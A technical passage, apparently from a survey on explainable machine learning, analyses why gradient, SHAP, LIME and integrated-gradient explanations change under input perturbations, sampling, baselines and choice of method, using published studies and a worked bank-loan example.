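The first-order rule also helps to explain why images are so vulnerable. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, analyse the simplest model whose gradient can change, a single unit S = g(w · x) with a smooth function g. Its gradient is g′(w · x) w and its Hessian is g″(w · x) wwᵀ. Dividing Hδ by the gradient gives the relative change for each feature:

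$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = (w\cdot\delta)\,\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}.$$

Suppose no feature may change by more than ε. The most effective perturbation δ changes every feature by ε, with the same sign as that feature's weight, so w · δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weight vector w has length 1 and its d weights are equal in size, w · δ is ε√d. The combined effect of these tiny changes therefore grows with the number of features.

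Suppose an image has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, the weights are ±0.01, g is a sigmoid and w · x = 2. If each input changes by 0.005 in the direction that raises w · x, little more than one of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file, w · x rises by 0.5. By the first-order rule, the gradient falls by about 38%, and the exact figure is about 33%. With 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1, the same change per input lowers the gradient by only 4%.

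This growth requires the perturbation to line up with the weights. If each input moved by 0.005 in a random direction, w · x would typically shift by 0.005 instead of 0.5, and the gradient by about 0.4%. The growth also requires the limit to apply to each input separately. If the limit applied to the length of the whole perturbation, w · δ could never exceed that length, whatever the dimension. Limiting each pixel makes sense for images because it keeps the change invisible. A loan form with ten entries has far fewer inputs across which small changes can add up.

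However, the one-unit model can't account for a changed saliency map. In this model, the saliency of every feature changes by the same proportion. Here every value falls by a third, so the pixels keep their relative importance. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total before comparing maps, which makes the two maps in this example identical. The same perturbation also changes the score as fast as possible, here from 0.88 to 0.92.

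To change the ranking of features, a network needs several units with different weights. For a layer of units whose outputs enter the score with weights vⱼ,

$$\nabla S(x+\delta)-\nabla S(x) \approx \sum_j v_j\, g''(w_j\cdot x)\,(w_j\cdot\delta)\,w_j.$$

Each unit's contribution to the saliency map grows or shrinks by its own factor. Suppose the score is the sum of two sigmoid units, one taking the first half of an image's 10,000 inputs and the other taking the second half, with weights of ±0.0141. The weighted sums are 1.9 for the first unit and 2.1 for the second. The sigmoid is slightly steeper at 1.9, so the first half of the image accounts for 54% of the total saliency, and each of its inputs has a higher saliency than every input in the second half.

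Suppose each input changes by 0.005 again, in the direction that raises the first sum by 0.354 and lowers the second by the same amount. The first half's share drops to 40%, and all 5,000 top-ranked inputs fall below the other 5,000. The score only goes from 1.761 to 1.756, because the two units' effects on it nearly cancel out.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove a more general result for units whose weight vectors are at right angles to one another. Among perturbations of a given length, the one that changes the gradient most follows a single unit's weight vector, whereas the score rises fastest along a combination of all the units' weight vectors. A network's predictions can therefore be robust near an input while its explanation is unstable.

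### A bound from curvature

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) study perturbations that don't change the score. The inputs with a given score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. If the gradient's direction changes a lot over a short distance along the surface, the surface must bend sharply.

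They make this precise with the normalised gradient n(x) = ∇S/‖∇S‖, which leaves out the overall fading seen in the one-unit model. The principal curvatures of the surface are the rates at which n turns as one moves in the surface's main directions, and λ_max is the largest in size. For a softplus network and two nearby inputs p and q with equal scores,

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q) \;\le\; \beta C\,d(p,q),$$

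where d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route between them along the surface. The theorem requires that this part of the surface be connected and that the gradient's length stay above some positive number c.

The proof first shows that the size of the Hessian is at most β times a constant that depends on the weights. Dividing by c, the minimum length of the gradient, limits the curvature, and adding up how much the gradient turns along the route gives the bound. The limit is therefore looser where the gradient is short. When a network's confidence in its answer is very high, its score may be almost flat, so the bound constrains the gradient's direction very little.

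In the bank's original network, the contour for a score of 1.00 runs from (1.00, 0.99) to (1.00, 1.00), turns a right angle and continues to (0.99, 1.00). The gradient changes only at the corner, where the curvature is infinite. Softplus rounds the corner and limits the curvature to β/√2. At β = 1, the first inequality limits the change between the two applicants to 0.01, which is almost exactly the actual change. At β = 1,000, the limit is more than 13, which is no constraint because two vectors of length 1 cannot differ by more than 2.

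In a later paper, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, drop the requirement that the score stay constant. The change in the gradient between two inputs is the integral of the Hessian along any path γ between them. If the Hessian's norm never exceeds H*, then

$$\|\nabla S(x)-\nabla S(x+\delta)\| \;\le\; H^{*}\cdot \mathrm{length}(\gamma),$$

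and for a straight path the length is just the size of the perturbation. The argument extends to ReLU networks if one treats the Hessian as a spike at each border. The integral then becomes a sum of the jumps along the path, like the single jump in the bank's network.

For fully connected networks, Dombrowski and colleagues also derive a limit on H* from the weights. It multiplies the norms of the layers together, so it grows very quickly with depth. For six layers with norms of 10 and softplus at β = 1, the largest term alone is 250 billion. Ghorbani and colleagues, who sketch a similar bound, warn that such bounds are rarely tight in practice, and *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients* treats the exact constants as intractable to compute. The formulas are more useful for identifying what to reduce (large weights and sharp activation functions) than for certifying a particular explanation.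 They also give only upper limits. High curvature somewhere near an input makes a large change possible, but a given perturbation may still have little effect.

### Depth and shattered gradients

Depth loosens the bounds and also affects how gradients vary from one input to the next. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured this variation in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* while studying why very deep networks are hard to train. They built networks with random weights, 200 ReLUs per layer and a single number as input, and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

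With one hidden layer, the gradient was the sum of the weights of the units that were on. As the input moved along the line, units switched one at a time, and each switch changed the gradient by one random weight. The plot therefore looked like a random walk, in which neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise, and the gradient at one input gave almost no information about the gradient at the next.

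Their explanation treats the gradient as a sum over active paths, those with every unit switched on. When the weights are random, different paths make uncorrelated contributions. The gradients at two inputs are therefore similar only to the extent that they share active paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of each layer's units are on for either input and a quarter are on for both. A unit that is on for the first input then has an even chance of being on for the second, and the correlation between the two gradients after L layers is

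$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{L}.$$

For 24 layers that is about one in 17 million.

This assumption suits two unrelated images better than an image and a slightly altered copy, which share most of their active units. For the altered copy, the correlation falls more slowly, but small differences in which units are active still compound with depth. If 99% of the active units in each layer stay active after a perturbation, the correlation is 0.99 after one layer and about 0.61 after 50.

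Most very deep image networks have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Balduzzi and colleagues show that skip connections, combined with batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples), slow the loss of correlation between gradients, so that the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L in a network with L layers. For 100 layers they predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also scales each block's contribution down to a tenth. In a plain 100-layer network the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

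This analysis is all about untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to lessen during training. The evidence from trained networks is mixed. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the graininess of gradient maps by their average spatial frequency. In their small convolutional networks, depth had little effect, skip connections had a slight effect, and batch normalisation made the maps much grainier. They note that their result on skip connections still has to be reconciled with the earlier work.

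Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute much of the graininess to the ReLU's sharp bend. Training a convolutional network with the smooth softplus function instead of ReLU cut their measure of graininess from 0.390 to 0.202. In a vision transformer, a different type of image network, the choice of activation function mattered much less, and the smooth GELU version was slightly grainier than the ReLU version (0.248 against 0.239). They conclude that the transformer's architecture has more influence than its activation function.

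These results don't settle whether depth makes explanations unstable, because a grainy map isn't necessarily unstable. A linear model with erratic weights has a very grainy saliency map, but the map is identical for every input. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured variation between the pixels of one map. Balduzzi and colleagues measured variation between the gradients at different inputs, which is what matters for stability. For trained networks, the shattering theory offers a plausible mechanism for instability but doesn't estimate how large the effect is.

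### Whether the method or the network is at fault

A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input, so after a perturbation it measures the sensitivity at a different input. If the two maps differ, the network responds differently at the two inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues, who did much to publicise unstable saliency maps, therefore say the gradient map is "doing what it is supposed to do" and don't think their results show that the methods are broken.

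The bank's two applicants illustrate this. For the applicant at (1.00, 0.99), a slight increase in debts raises the score, while a slight increase in late payments has no effect. For the applicant at (0.99, 1.00), the reverse is true. A method that gave both applicants the same gradient would be wrong about at least one of them. Mehrpanah and colleagues similarly attribute graininess in saliency maps to fine detail that the network uses for its predictions.

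Others blame the explanation method. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* says a good explanation technique should have continuity, and criticizes the gradient because it varies strongly even where the function varies little. Sarpong and Commey list continuity among the axioms proposed for attributions, along with a stricter axiom that limits how much an explanation can change relative to the change in input. They note that raw gradient maps satisfy neither in practice.

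Sundararajan and colleagues require that if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and get different scores, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The gradient fails this test for the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its gradient is zero for any x above 1. Between x = 0.99 and x = 1.01, the gradient falls from 1 to 0, while integrated gradients from a zero baseline moves only from 0.99 to 1.00. The contribution of x to the score hardly changes between the two inputs, but the gradient jumps because it measures how fast the score changes with x.

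The gradient correctly gives the slope but is a poor measure of contribution. Dombrowski and colleagues propose two repairs. In their first paper, they smooth only the copy of the network that produces the explanation, and in the second they train a smoother network. The first repair leaves the bank's model unchanged, but Mehrpanah and colleagues warn that the explanation then describes a surrogate whose behaviour may differ from the model's.

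Calling a network fragile because its saliency map is unstable can also be misleading, since the instability alone isn't evidence that the network is badly trained or that its predictions are unreliable. For example, taking the larger of two risks is a sensible rule, and its score never changes faster than its inputs do. It has only one border, where the two risks are equal, but a small change to an applicant near that border can switch the gradient entirely from one risk to the other.

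If the applicant at (1.00, 0.99) reduced only her debt risk to 0.80, her score would stop falling at 0.99, because late payments would then be the larger risk. If she relied on her gradient, she would expect a score of 0.80, which would get her the loan, but the gradient is correct for only the first 0.01 of the reduction. Both applicants need to reduce both risks to 0.80, and neither could tell this from their gradient.

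## How much explanations change when inputs are perturbed

For real networks, the mathematical limits on how much an explanation can change are so loose that only experiments can show the actual change. Some experiments add random noise to an input and measure the typical change in the explanation. Others use an optimiser to search for the small perturbation that changes the explanation most. Noise tests better indicate how explanations will vary when a hospital scans the same patient twice. Searches matter when someone might tamper with the scan, or when a supervisor wants a guarantee that covers every nearby input.

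### Measures of change

Spearman's rank correlation compares the whole ranking of features before and after the perturbation. If feature i moves from rank rᵢ to rank r′ᵢ among d features, and no scores are tied, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (r_i - r'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It weights every rank equally, so features that hardly matter can dominate the result. Suppose a saliency map has 50,000 pixels, of which 1,000 have high scores and the rest are close to zero. If noise randomly shuffles the ranks of the other 49,000 and leaves the top 1,000 in place, the correlation falls to about 0.06.

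Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that stay in the top k after a perturbation. It ignores unimportant pixels, but it doesn't account for how close the scores are or where the features are in the image. If the two highest scores are nearly tied and swap places, top-1 overlap falls from 100% to zero. A thin bright outline that shifts by one pixel can have almost no overlap with the original, although the two maps look the same.

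Rank correlation and top-1 overlap can both be misleading, as the bank's two applicants show. Their Shapley values hardly differ, at (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), while their gradients are completely different, at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Yet in both cases the rank correlation is −1 and the top-1 overlap is zero.

For images, Ghorbani and colleagues also measure how far the map's centre of mass moves. If the scores add up to 1, the centre is

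$$C = \sum_{i,j} \phi_{ij}\,(i, j).$$

Of the three measures, this shift best matched how different the maps looked. But it misses any rearrangement that leaves the map's center of mass in place, such as a bright disc turning into a ring around the same point. It is also meaningless for a loan form, whose entries have no positions.

The local Lipschitz ratio, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio of change in explanation to change in input, does distinguish the bank's two cases, since it is 1 for the Shapley values and 100 for the gradient. But it depends on the explanation's scale, so multiplying every attribution by ten makes the ratio ten times larger without changing the picture. A very high ratio can also come from a tiny change in the explanation divided by an even tinier change in the input. No search can try every nearby input, so the highest ratio found is only a lower bound on the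 true maximum.

Some inputs, such as a person's marital status, can't change by a small amount. For these, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a weaker version that compares only real examples from a test set X:

$$\tilde L_X(x) = \max_{z \in X,\ \|z-x\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(z)\|}{\|x-z\|}.$$

### Saliency maps under noise and under attack

In 2017, Ghorbani and colleagues took 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, that the convolutional network SqueezeNet had classified correctly. They explained each classification with the input gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. They then changed each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 intensity levels, too little for a person to notice, and explained the classifications of the altered images.

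Their search looks for the perturbation δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(\phi(x),\,\phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{such that } \|\delta\|_\infty \le 8 \text{ and the label stays the same,}$$

where D measures the difference between two explanations. It takes 300 small steps, each in a direction that increases D, and keeps the image with the most altered explanation among those that still get the original label. One version of D rewards lower scores for the original top pixels, and another rewards moving the centre of mass. A third rewards higher scores in a region that the attacker has picked in advance.

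Random noise alone changed the maps a lot. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 levels, on average less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whichever method they used. (Two unrelated maps of 50,000 pixels would share about 2%.) The searches changed the maps far more. For a photograph of a trailer truck, the searches moved the focus of all three methods' maps to a cloud above the truck, and the network still labelled the image a trailer truck.

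Integrated gradients were the most robust to the searches on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images. Maps for CIFAR-10 were also more stable overall than those for ImageNet. This fits the argument that small changes add up across many pixels, but the CIFAR-10 network also had a different architecture, so image size may not be the only reason.

Ordinary noise changes the maps less than the 30% figure suggests. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change the maps' overall shape, although small pockets within them were sensitive. Someone looking only at which part of the picture is bright might notice no difference, while software that extracts the exact top pixels would return mostly different ones. Moving the bright region itself required searching for a suitable perturbation.

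### Explanations by training example

Some explanations identify influential training examples instead of features. An influence function estimates how much the network's error on a test image would change if a particular training image were given more weight in training. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this method on a network that tells roses from sunflowers. They retrained only the last layer of a pretrained image network on 1,000 pictures and used 200 others for the test.

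Their attack took a single step designed to reduce the influence of the three most influential training images. With changes of 8 levels per pixel, only about 2 of the 5 most influential images stayed in the top 5, and the influences before and after were essentially uncorrelated. In one case the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, but the most influential training images were now pink and red roses. Random noise changed the influences much less, leaving a rank correlation of 0.8 even at about 10 levels.

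More recent work on this type of explanation perturbs the training data instead of the test image. Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, try to prove which pairs of training examples would keep their order of influence under every small change to the data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could prove this for none of the pairs using Euclidean distance, but for 68.7% using a distance adapted to the network's internal features.

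The 0% result means that the bound was too loose to rule out a swap for any pair, not that every pair would swap. The improvement also depends on a new definition of a small change. Under the adapted distance, a shift counts as large if it is in a direction where the data hardly vary, so the guarantee covers fewer such shifts.

### Why LIME is especially unstable

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared seven methods on a convolutional network that reads handwritten digits. Adding Gaussian noise to the images barely changed the predicted probability, but the explanations varied considerably, sometimes dramatically for LIME and for occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time. They then searched, for each of 100 test images, for the perturbation that most changed the explanation relative to the change in the input. These perturbations affected every method significantly, and LIME most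 of all. Because LIME and SHAP are slow, the search tried only 40 perturbations for each of them, against 200 for the other methods, so the comparison, if anything, understates how unstable LIME is.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's result to its sparse, superpixel-based explanations. For images, LIME switches off superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and its linear model gives a weight to only a few of them. All the pixels in a selected patch share its weight, and the other patches get zero.

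Suppose two patches of 100 pixels each have weights of 0.31 and 0.30, and the explanation shows only the patch with the larger weight. A slight perturbation swaps the two weights. If the explanation showed both patches, every pixel's score would change by 0.01. Because it shows only one, 100 pixels fall from 0.31 to 0 and another 100 rise from 0 to 0.31, which makes the change in the map 31 times as large. A perturbation can also shift the borders between patches, so that LIME scores different pieces of the image.

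Random sampling makes this worse. Unless the software fixes its random seed, LIME hides different sets of patches each time, so two runs on the same image can disagree. The ratio divides that disagreement by the distance between the inputs, so it can become very large when the inputs are nearly identical. Some of LIME's measured sensitivity to the input may therefore come from its random sampling.

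Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also tested LIME and SHAP on tabular data, but mostly with random forests, which combine many decision trees, rather than neural networks. In data on Boston house prices, they found pairs of extremely similar inputs with considerably different explanations. However, a forest's output jumps at thresholds, so some of the difference may accurately reflect the model's behavior.

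### Which inputs count as similar

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that stability tests in general count an explanation as unstable when it changes because the model's output changed. The tests treat two images as similar if they look alike or have similar pixel values, but the network may respond to them quite differently. When Kiourti and colleagues added noise of up to 0.05 to each value in an image, the network misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

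Ghorbani and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this problem by rejecting any image whose predicted label changed, and they report that the network's confidence didn't change significantly either. But when a network is confident, its scores can change a lot without changing its probabilities much. With two classes, raising the gap between their scores from 8 to 12 raises the probability of the higher-scoring class only from 99.97% to 99.999%.

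Kiourti and colleagues therefore count an input x̃ as similar to x only if the network also gives it a similar score. If F_y is the score for the predicted class, before the network converts scores into probabilities, the set of similar inputs is

$$S = \big\{\tilde x : |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta,\ \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho\big\}.$$

Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the explanation of x and the explanations of inputs drawn from S:

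$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[\|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde x)\|_2\big].$$

To get such inputs, they train a small image generator on about 1,500 copies of the original image, with a penalty that depends on the network's score. This measures typical change, not the worst case.

Tests of the new measure used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained network for each. The badly trained networks had only one or two passes through the training data. An older measure, which takes the largest change in explanation among nearby training examples, ranked the explanation methods differently depending on the network. For CIFAR-10, it ranked integrated gradients last on the well-trained network and fourth on the badly trained one. The new measure gave the same ranking for both networks on every dataset.

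A measure that reflects only the explanation method should rank methods in the same order on every network. But the order could also stay the same because OSR doesn't rescale the explanations, so a method that produces larger numbers could score as less stable on every network.

The new test may also compare inputs that the network scores quite differently, which is the fault it was meant to correct. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately chose a high δ, and their sample images use 5. If the scores for the other classes stay the same, a drop of 5 lowers a probability of 99.9% to about 87%. The generator's penalty, as printed, pushes the score down until the drop reaches δ.

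Explanations would still be unstable under a stricter limit. The bank's two applicants are very close together and have exactly the same score, so they count as similar even if δ is zero, yet their gradients point to different risks. The two bull mastiff photographs also had almost the same probability, about 0.73. At that level, any sizeable shift in the score relative to the other classes would have changed the probability noticeably. The objection is a good reason not to rank explanation methods using only one network, but it can't explain cases like these.

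Kiourti and colleagues also found that more stable methods can be less faithful. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the second most stable method by their measure, but its attributions were the worst at predicting how the score changes when features are removed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were less stable but more faithful.

### Vision transformers

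All the image experiments so far used convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and use attention to combine information from them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids of the two, using the same 1,000 photographs. They applied three small random perturbations to each photograph and calculated max-sensitivity, which measures the largest resulting change in the map. This is a noise test and doesn't search for the worst perturbation, despite the name max-sensitivity.

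The table gives average max-sensitivity for some of the methods on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and three transformers. Lower numbers mean more stable maps.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.75 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
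| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | 1.68 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.09 | – | – |

LIME is again among the least stable methods, eight years after the first comparison. Grad-CAM is stable on two of these four networks and unstable on the other two, so a test on ResNet-50 would not have reliably predicted its stability on ViT-B/16.

The figure of 17.18 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, comes from a few extreme cases. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images, the mean was 18.1 and the worst case 523, but the median was 2.0, so the average greatly overstates the change for most images. They trace the extreme values to a formula whose denominator can come close to zero.

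The two most stable methods on ViT-B/16, attention rollout and RISE, also produce the least concentrated maps. Attention rollout multiplies the network's attention weights together across its layers and produces a nearly flat map. Its brightest pixel fell inside a box drawn around the object 64% of the time, against 61% for a random point. RISE, which averages thousands of random masks weighted by how well the network still classifies the masked image, spreads its scores even more evenly. LIME's maps are the most concentrated. A nearly flat map has little room to change, so low sensitivity can mean that the map is uninformative.

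Attention rollout was also the most stable method in *AtomEx* (2026), which tested a vision transformer recognising beagles. *AtomEx* added mild noise to 43 images without changing any of the model's decisions, and compared the highlighted regions before and after. The overlap, measured as the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, averaged 0.94 for attention rollout, 0.66 for Grad-CAM and 0.58 for integrated gradients. Grad-CAM was therefore more stable than integrated gradients, the reverse of their order on ViT-B/16 in the table. For two regions of equal size, an overlap of 0.58 means that about 73% of the highlighted pixels stayed highlighted. That is much higher than the 30% for SqueezeNet, but the noise and the size of the regions were different.

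*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) tests larger changes that still shouldn't matter, such as flipping an image left to right. Two vision transformers scored 0.14 and 0.15 on its stability measure, where higher is better. Special training raised these scores to 0.27 and 0.23, which suggests that much of the instability came from the networks rather than the explanation method.

For worst-case changes, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, searched for the perturbation that turns the explanation furthest from its original direction. They scale both maps to length 1 and measure the distance between them, with a small penalty for changing the network's output. If α is the angle between the maps, that distance is

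$$\left\|\frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|} - \frac{\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x')\|}\right\| = 2\sin\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

One experiment used 500 test images and two models, a ResNet50 and a ViT-B/16, trained from scratch on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Attacks changed the input gradient by an average distance of 0.61 on the ResNet50 (an angle of about 35 degrees) and 0.11 on the ViT-B/16 (about 6 degrees). Random perturbations changed it by 0.23 and 0.05, respectively.

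Worst cases are hard to measure, and these attack figures may be far below the true maximum. For integrated gradients on the ResNet50, the average distance was 0.10 under attack but 0.20 with random perturbations. A maximum can't be smaller than an average over the same set of perturbations, so either the search missed much worse cases or the two tests used perturbations of different sizes.

The two studies also reached opposite results for transformers. With random perturbations, Nishankar and colleagues found the input gradient more than three times as sensitive on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, while Mehrpanah and colleagues found it less than a quarter as sensitive. Nishankar and colleagues used public pretrained networks and scaled each map's absolute values to between 0 and 1. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained their own networks on far less data, replaced the transformer's usual smooth activation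 function with ReLU, and compared only the directions of the maps. These differences could explain the conflict, so it is not yet clear whether transformers make explanations more or less stable.

An explanation method that is stable under noise can still be unstable under attack. Attention rollout did best in both noise tests above, and Mehrpanah and colleagues' search changed it by only 0.12 on the Imagenette transformer. But on a smaller transformer trained on CIFAR-10, the same kind of search changed it by 0.70, or about 41 degrees.

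These recent measurements are all for images, and there is no simple way to convert them into figures for a credit network or a language model. Every pixel in a photograph can change by 3% without anyone noticing, but the smallest change to a sentence usually replaces a word or part of one, and many entries on a loan form are categories, which can't change by a small amount. The ratio that compares only real examples is a more natural test for those inputs. A bank could use it to check whether applicants with nearly identical forms and the same decision receive similar explanations.

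## Why the same input can receive different explanations

An applicant who asks a bank twice why it rejected her application could get two different answers even if nothing on her form has changed. The explanation software may draw different random samples, an analyst may choose another baseline or method, or the bank may have retrained its neural network. Differences caused by sampling are errors that more computation reduces. The other changes alter what the explanation is about, so two conflicting answers can both be correct.

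### Random sampling

Software often estimates Shapley values from m random orders of the features. If a feature's contribution varies between orders with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt m},$$

and halving it takes four times as many samples.

Take the applicant with risks of 1.00 for debts and 0.99 for late payments, whose exact Shapley values are 0.505 and 0.495. Each order gives debts either 1.00 or 0.01, so with 100 random orders the estimate is typically off by about 0.05. That sounds tolerable, but the two values are only 0.01 apart, so 46% of runs would rank late payments first. Getting the ranking right in 98% of runs would take about 39,000 random orders. (With two features one would simply try both orders, but near-ties cause the same trouble among thirty.)

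LIME's random error comes from the part of the network's output that its linear model can't fit. If n samples switch each feature on or off with equal probability and are weighted equally, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly 2r/√n, where r is the typical size of the fit's errors. For the refused applicant with a missed payment and a default, the best linear fit is off by ¼ on every combination of the two, so with 100 samples each coefficient of ½ has a standard error of 0.05. If the network were linear in these two features, the fit would have no errors and LIME would return the same coefficients every time. Interactions between features therefore make a network's explanations harder to estimate and to summarise.

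SHAP has another source of randomness, which affects even linear models. It fills in absent features with values from background data, usually a small sample of rows. In the linear loan model, the SHAP value for debts is −3 times the difference between the applicant's debts and the sample average, measured in units of $10,000. If debts have a standard deviation of $15,000, the average of a 100-row sample has a standard error of $1,500. An applicant's SHAP value of −3 for debts would then have a standard error of 0.45.

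Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured the effect on real credit data. They kept each trained model fixed and explained its predictions for the same people five times, each time with a different sample of 100 background rows, a size that SHAP's official tutorials often use. For a transformer trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 loan records with ten features, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. The software could evaluate up to 1,024 subsets of features, enough to cover every subset of the ten, so the disagreement probably came from the background rows. On two smaller datasets, the most common top feature ranked first in 96–97% of runs.

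The attribution values themselves changed little between runs, which suggests that many features were nearly tied. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several models had less consistent explanations for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

Larger background samples help, but a single run for 9,000 people already took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. A popular shortcut replaces the background rows with a few cluster centres. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs much more consistent. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, though, cluster centres gave results roughly three to eight times as far from the full-training-data results as random rows did. They don't treat this gap as simply an error, because changing the background also changes the quantity being estimated.

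### The baseline

In the linear loan model, an applicant with $30,000 in income and $30,000 in debt scores −2. The table shows how the explanation of that score changes across three baselines.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income contributes | Debts contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No income and no debts | 1 | +6 | −9 |
| Average applicant ($40,000 and $20,000) | 3 | −2 | −3 |
| An approved applicant ($60,000 and $10,000) | 10 | −6 | −6 |

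Her income counts in her favour in the first row and against her in the other two. Every row is exact and adds up to −2, so no amount of extra sampling would bring them together. She has more income than someone with none and less than the average applicant. (The bank would lend to the person in the first row, who has no income at all, so a baseline of zeros can be a strange point of comparison.)

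A baseline can also change without anyone meaning to change it. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add a constant vector m to every input and adjust the biases in the first layer to compensate:

$$\tilde x = x + m, \qquad \tilde b = b - Wm, \qquad W\tilde x + \tilde b = Wx + b.$$

Every later layer receives the same numbers as before, so the two networks give identical outputs and have identical gradients. But gradient times input gains an extra term:

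$$\tilde x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + m_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Suppose the bank starts recording income as income minus $40,000, and changes the constant in its formula from 1 to 9 to compensate. Every applicant gets the same score as before, but for the applicant who earns $30,000, gradient times input for income changes from +6 to −2.

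Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network that reads handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. In one version black pixels were 0 and white pixels 1, and in the other they were −1 and 0. The gradient maps were identical. Gradient times input gave different maps for the two versions, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, because zero is black in one version and white in the other. With the darkest value in the data as the baseline, integrated gradients gave matching maps. When the constant shift was a checkerboard pattern, however, the maps differed with every baseline they tried, and the checkerboard showed up in the saliency map. They also designed a shift to put a hand-drawn cat into the explanation of a digit.

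Integrated gradients would still give the same attributions if the analyst shifted the baseline along with the data, because x − x′ and the gradients along the path would stay the same. The failures come from defining the baseline by a number, such as zero, instead of by what it represents, such as a blank page or a clean credit record. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which protects some methods against constant shifts, but warn that it won't cover every possible transformation.

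### The choice of method

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought that the raw scores of different methods weren't comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign.

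Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these habits. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two methods' explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one using Spearman's rank correlation and the other using the share of feature pairs that are in the same order.

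For the loan applicant in the linear model above, the gradient is (2, −3) and the SHAP values are (−2, −3). Both methods rank debts above income, so feature agreement and rank agreement are 1. But they give income opposite signs, so sign agreement and signed rank agreement are ½. Both signs are correct, because the gradient shows that more income would raise her score, while the SHAP value shows that her below-average income lowers her score relative to the average.

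Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on tabular, text and image data. They used enough samples for the explanations to converge, so sampling error can't account for much of the disagreement. One dataset, COMPAS, described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced feature rankings that were negatively correlated for multiple defendants.

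Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. It was severe for a network that classifies news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. The image results depended heavily on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP, which scored whole segments of each image, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

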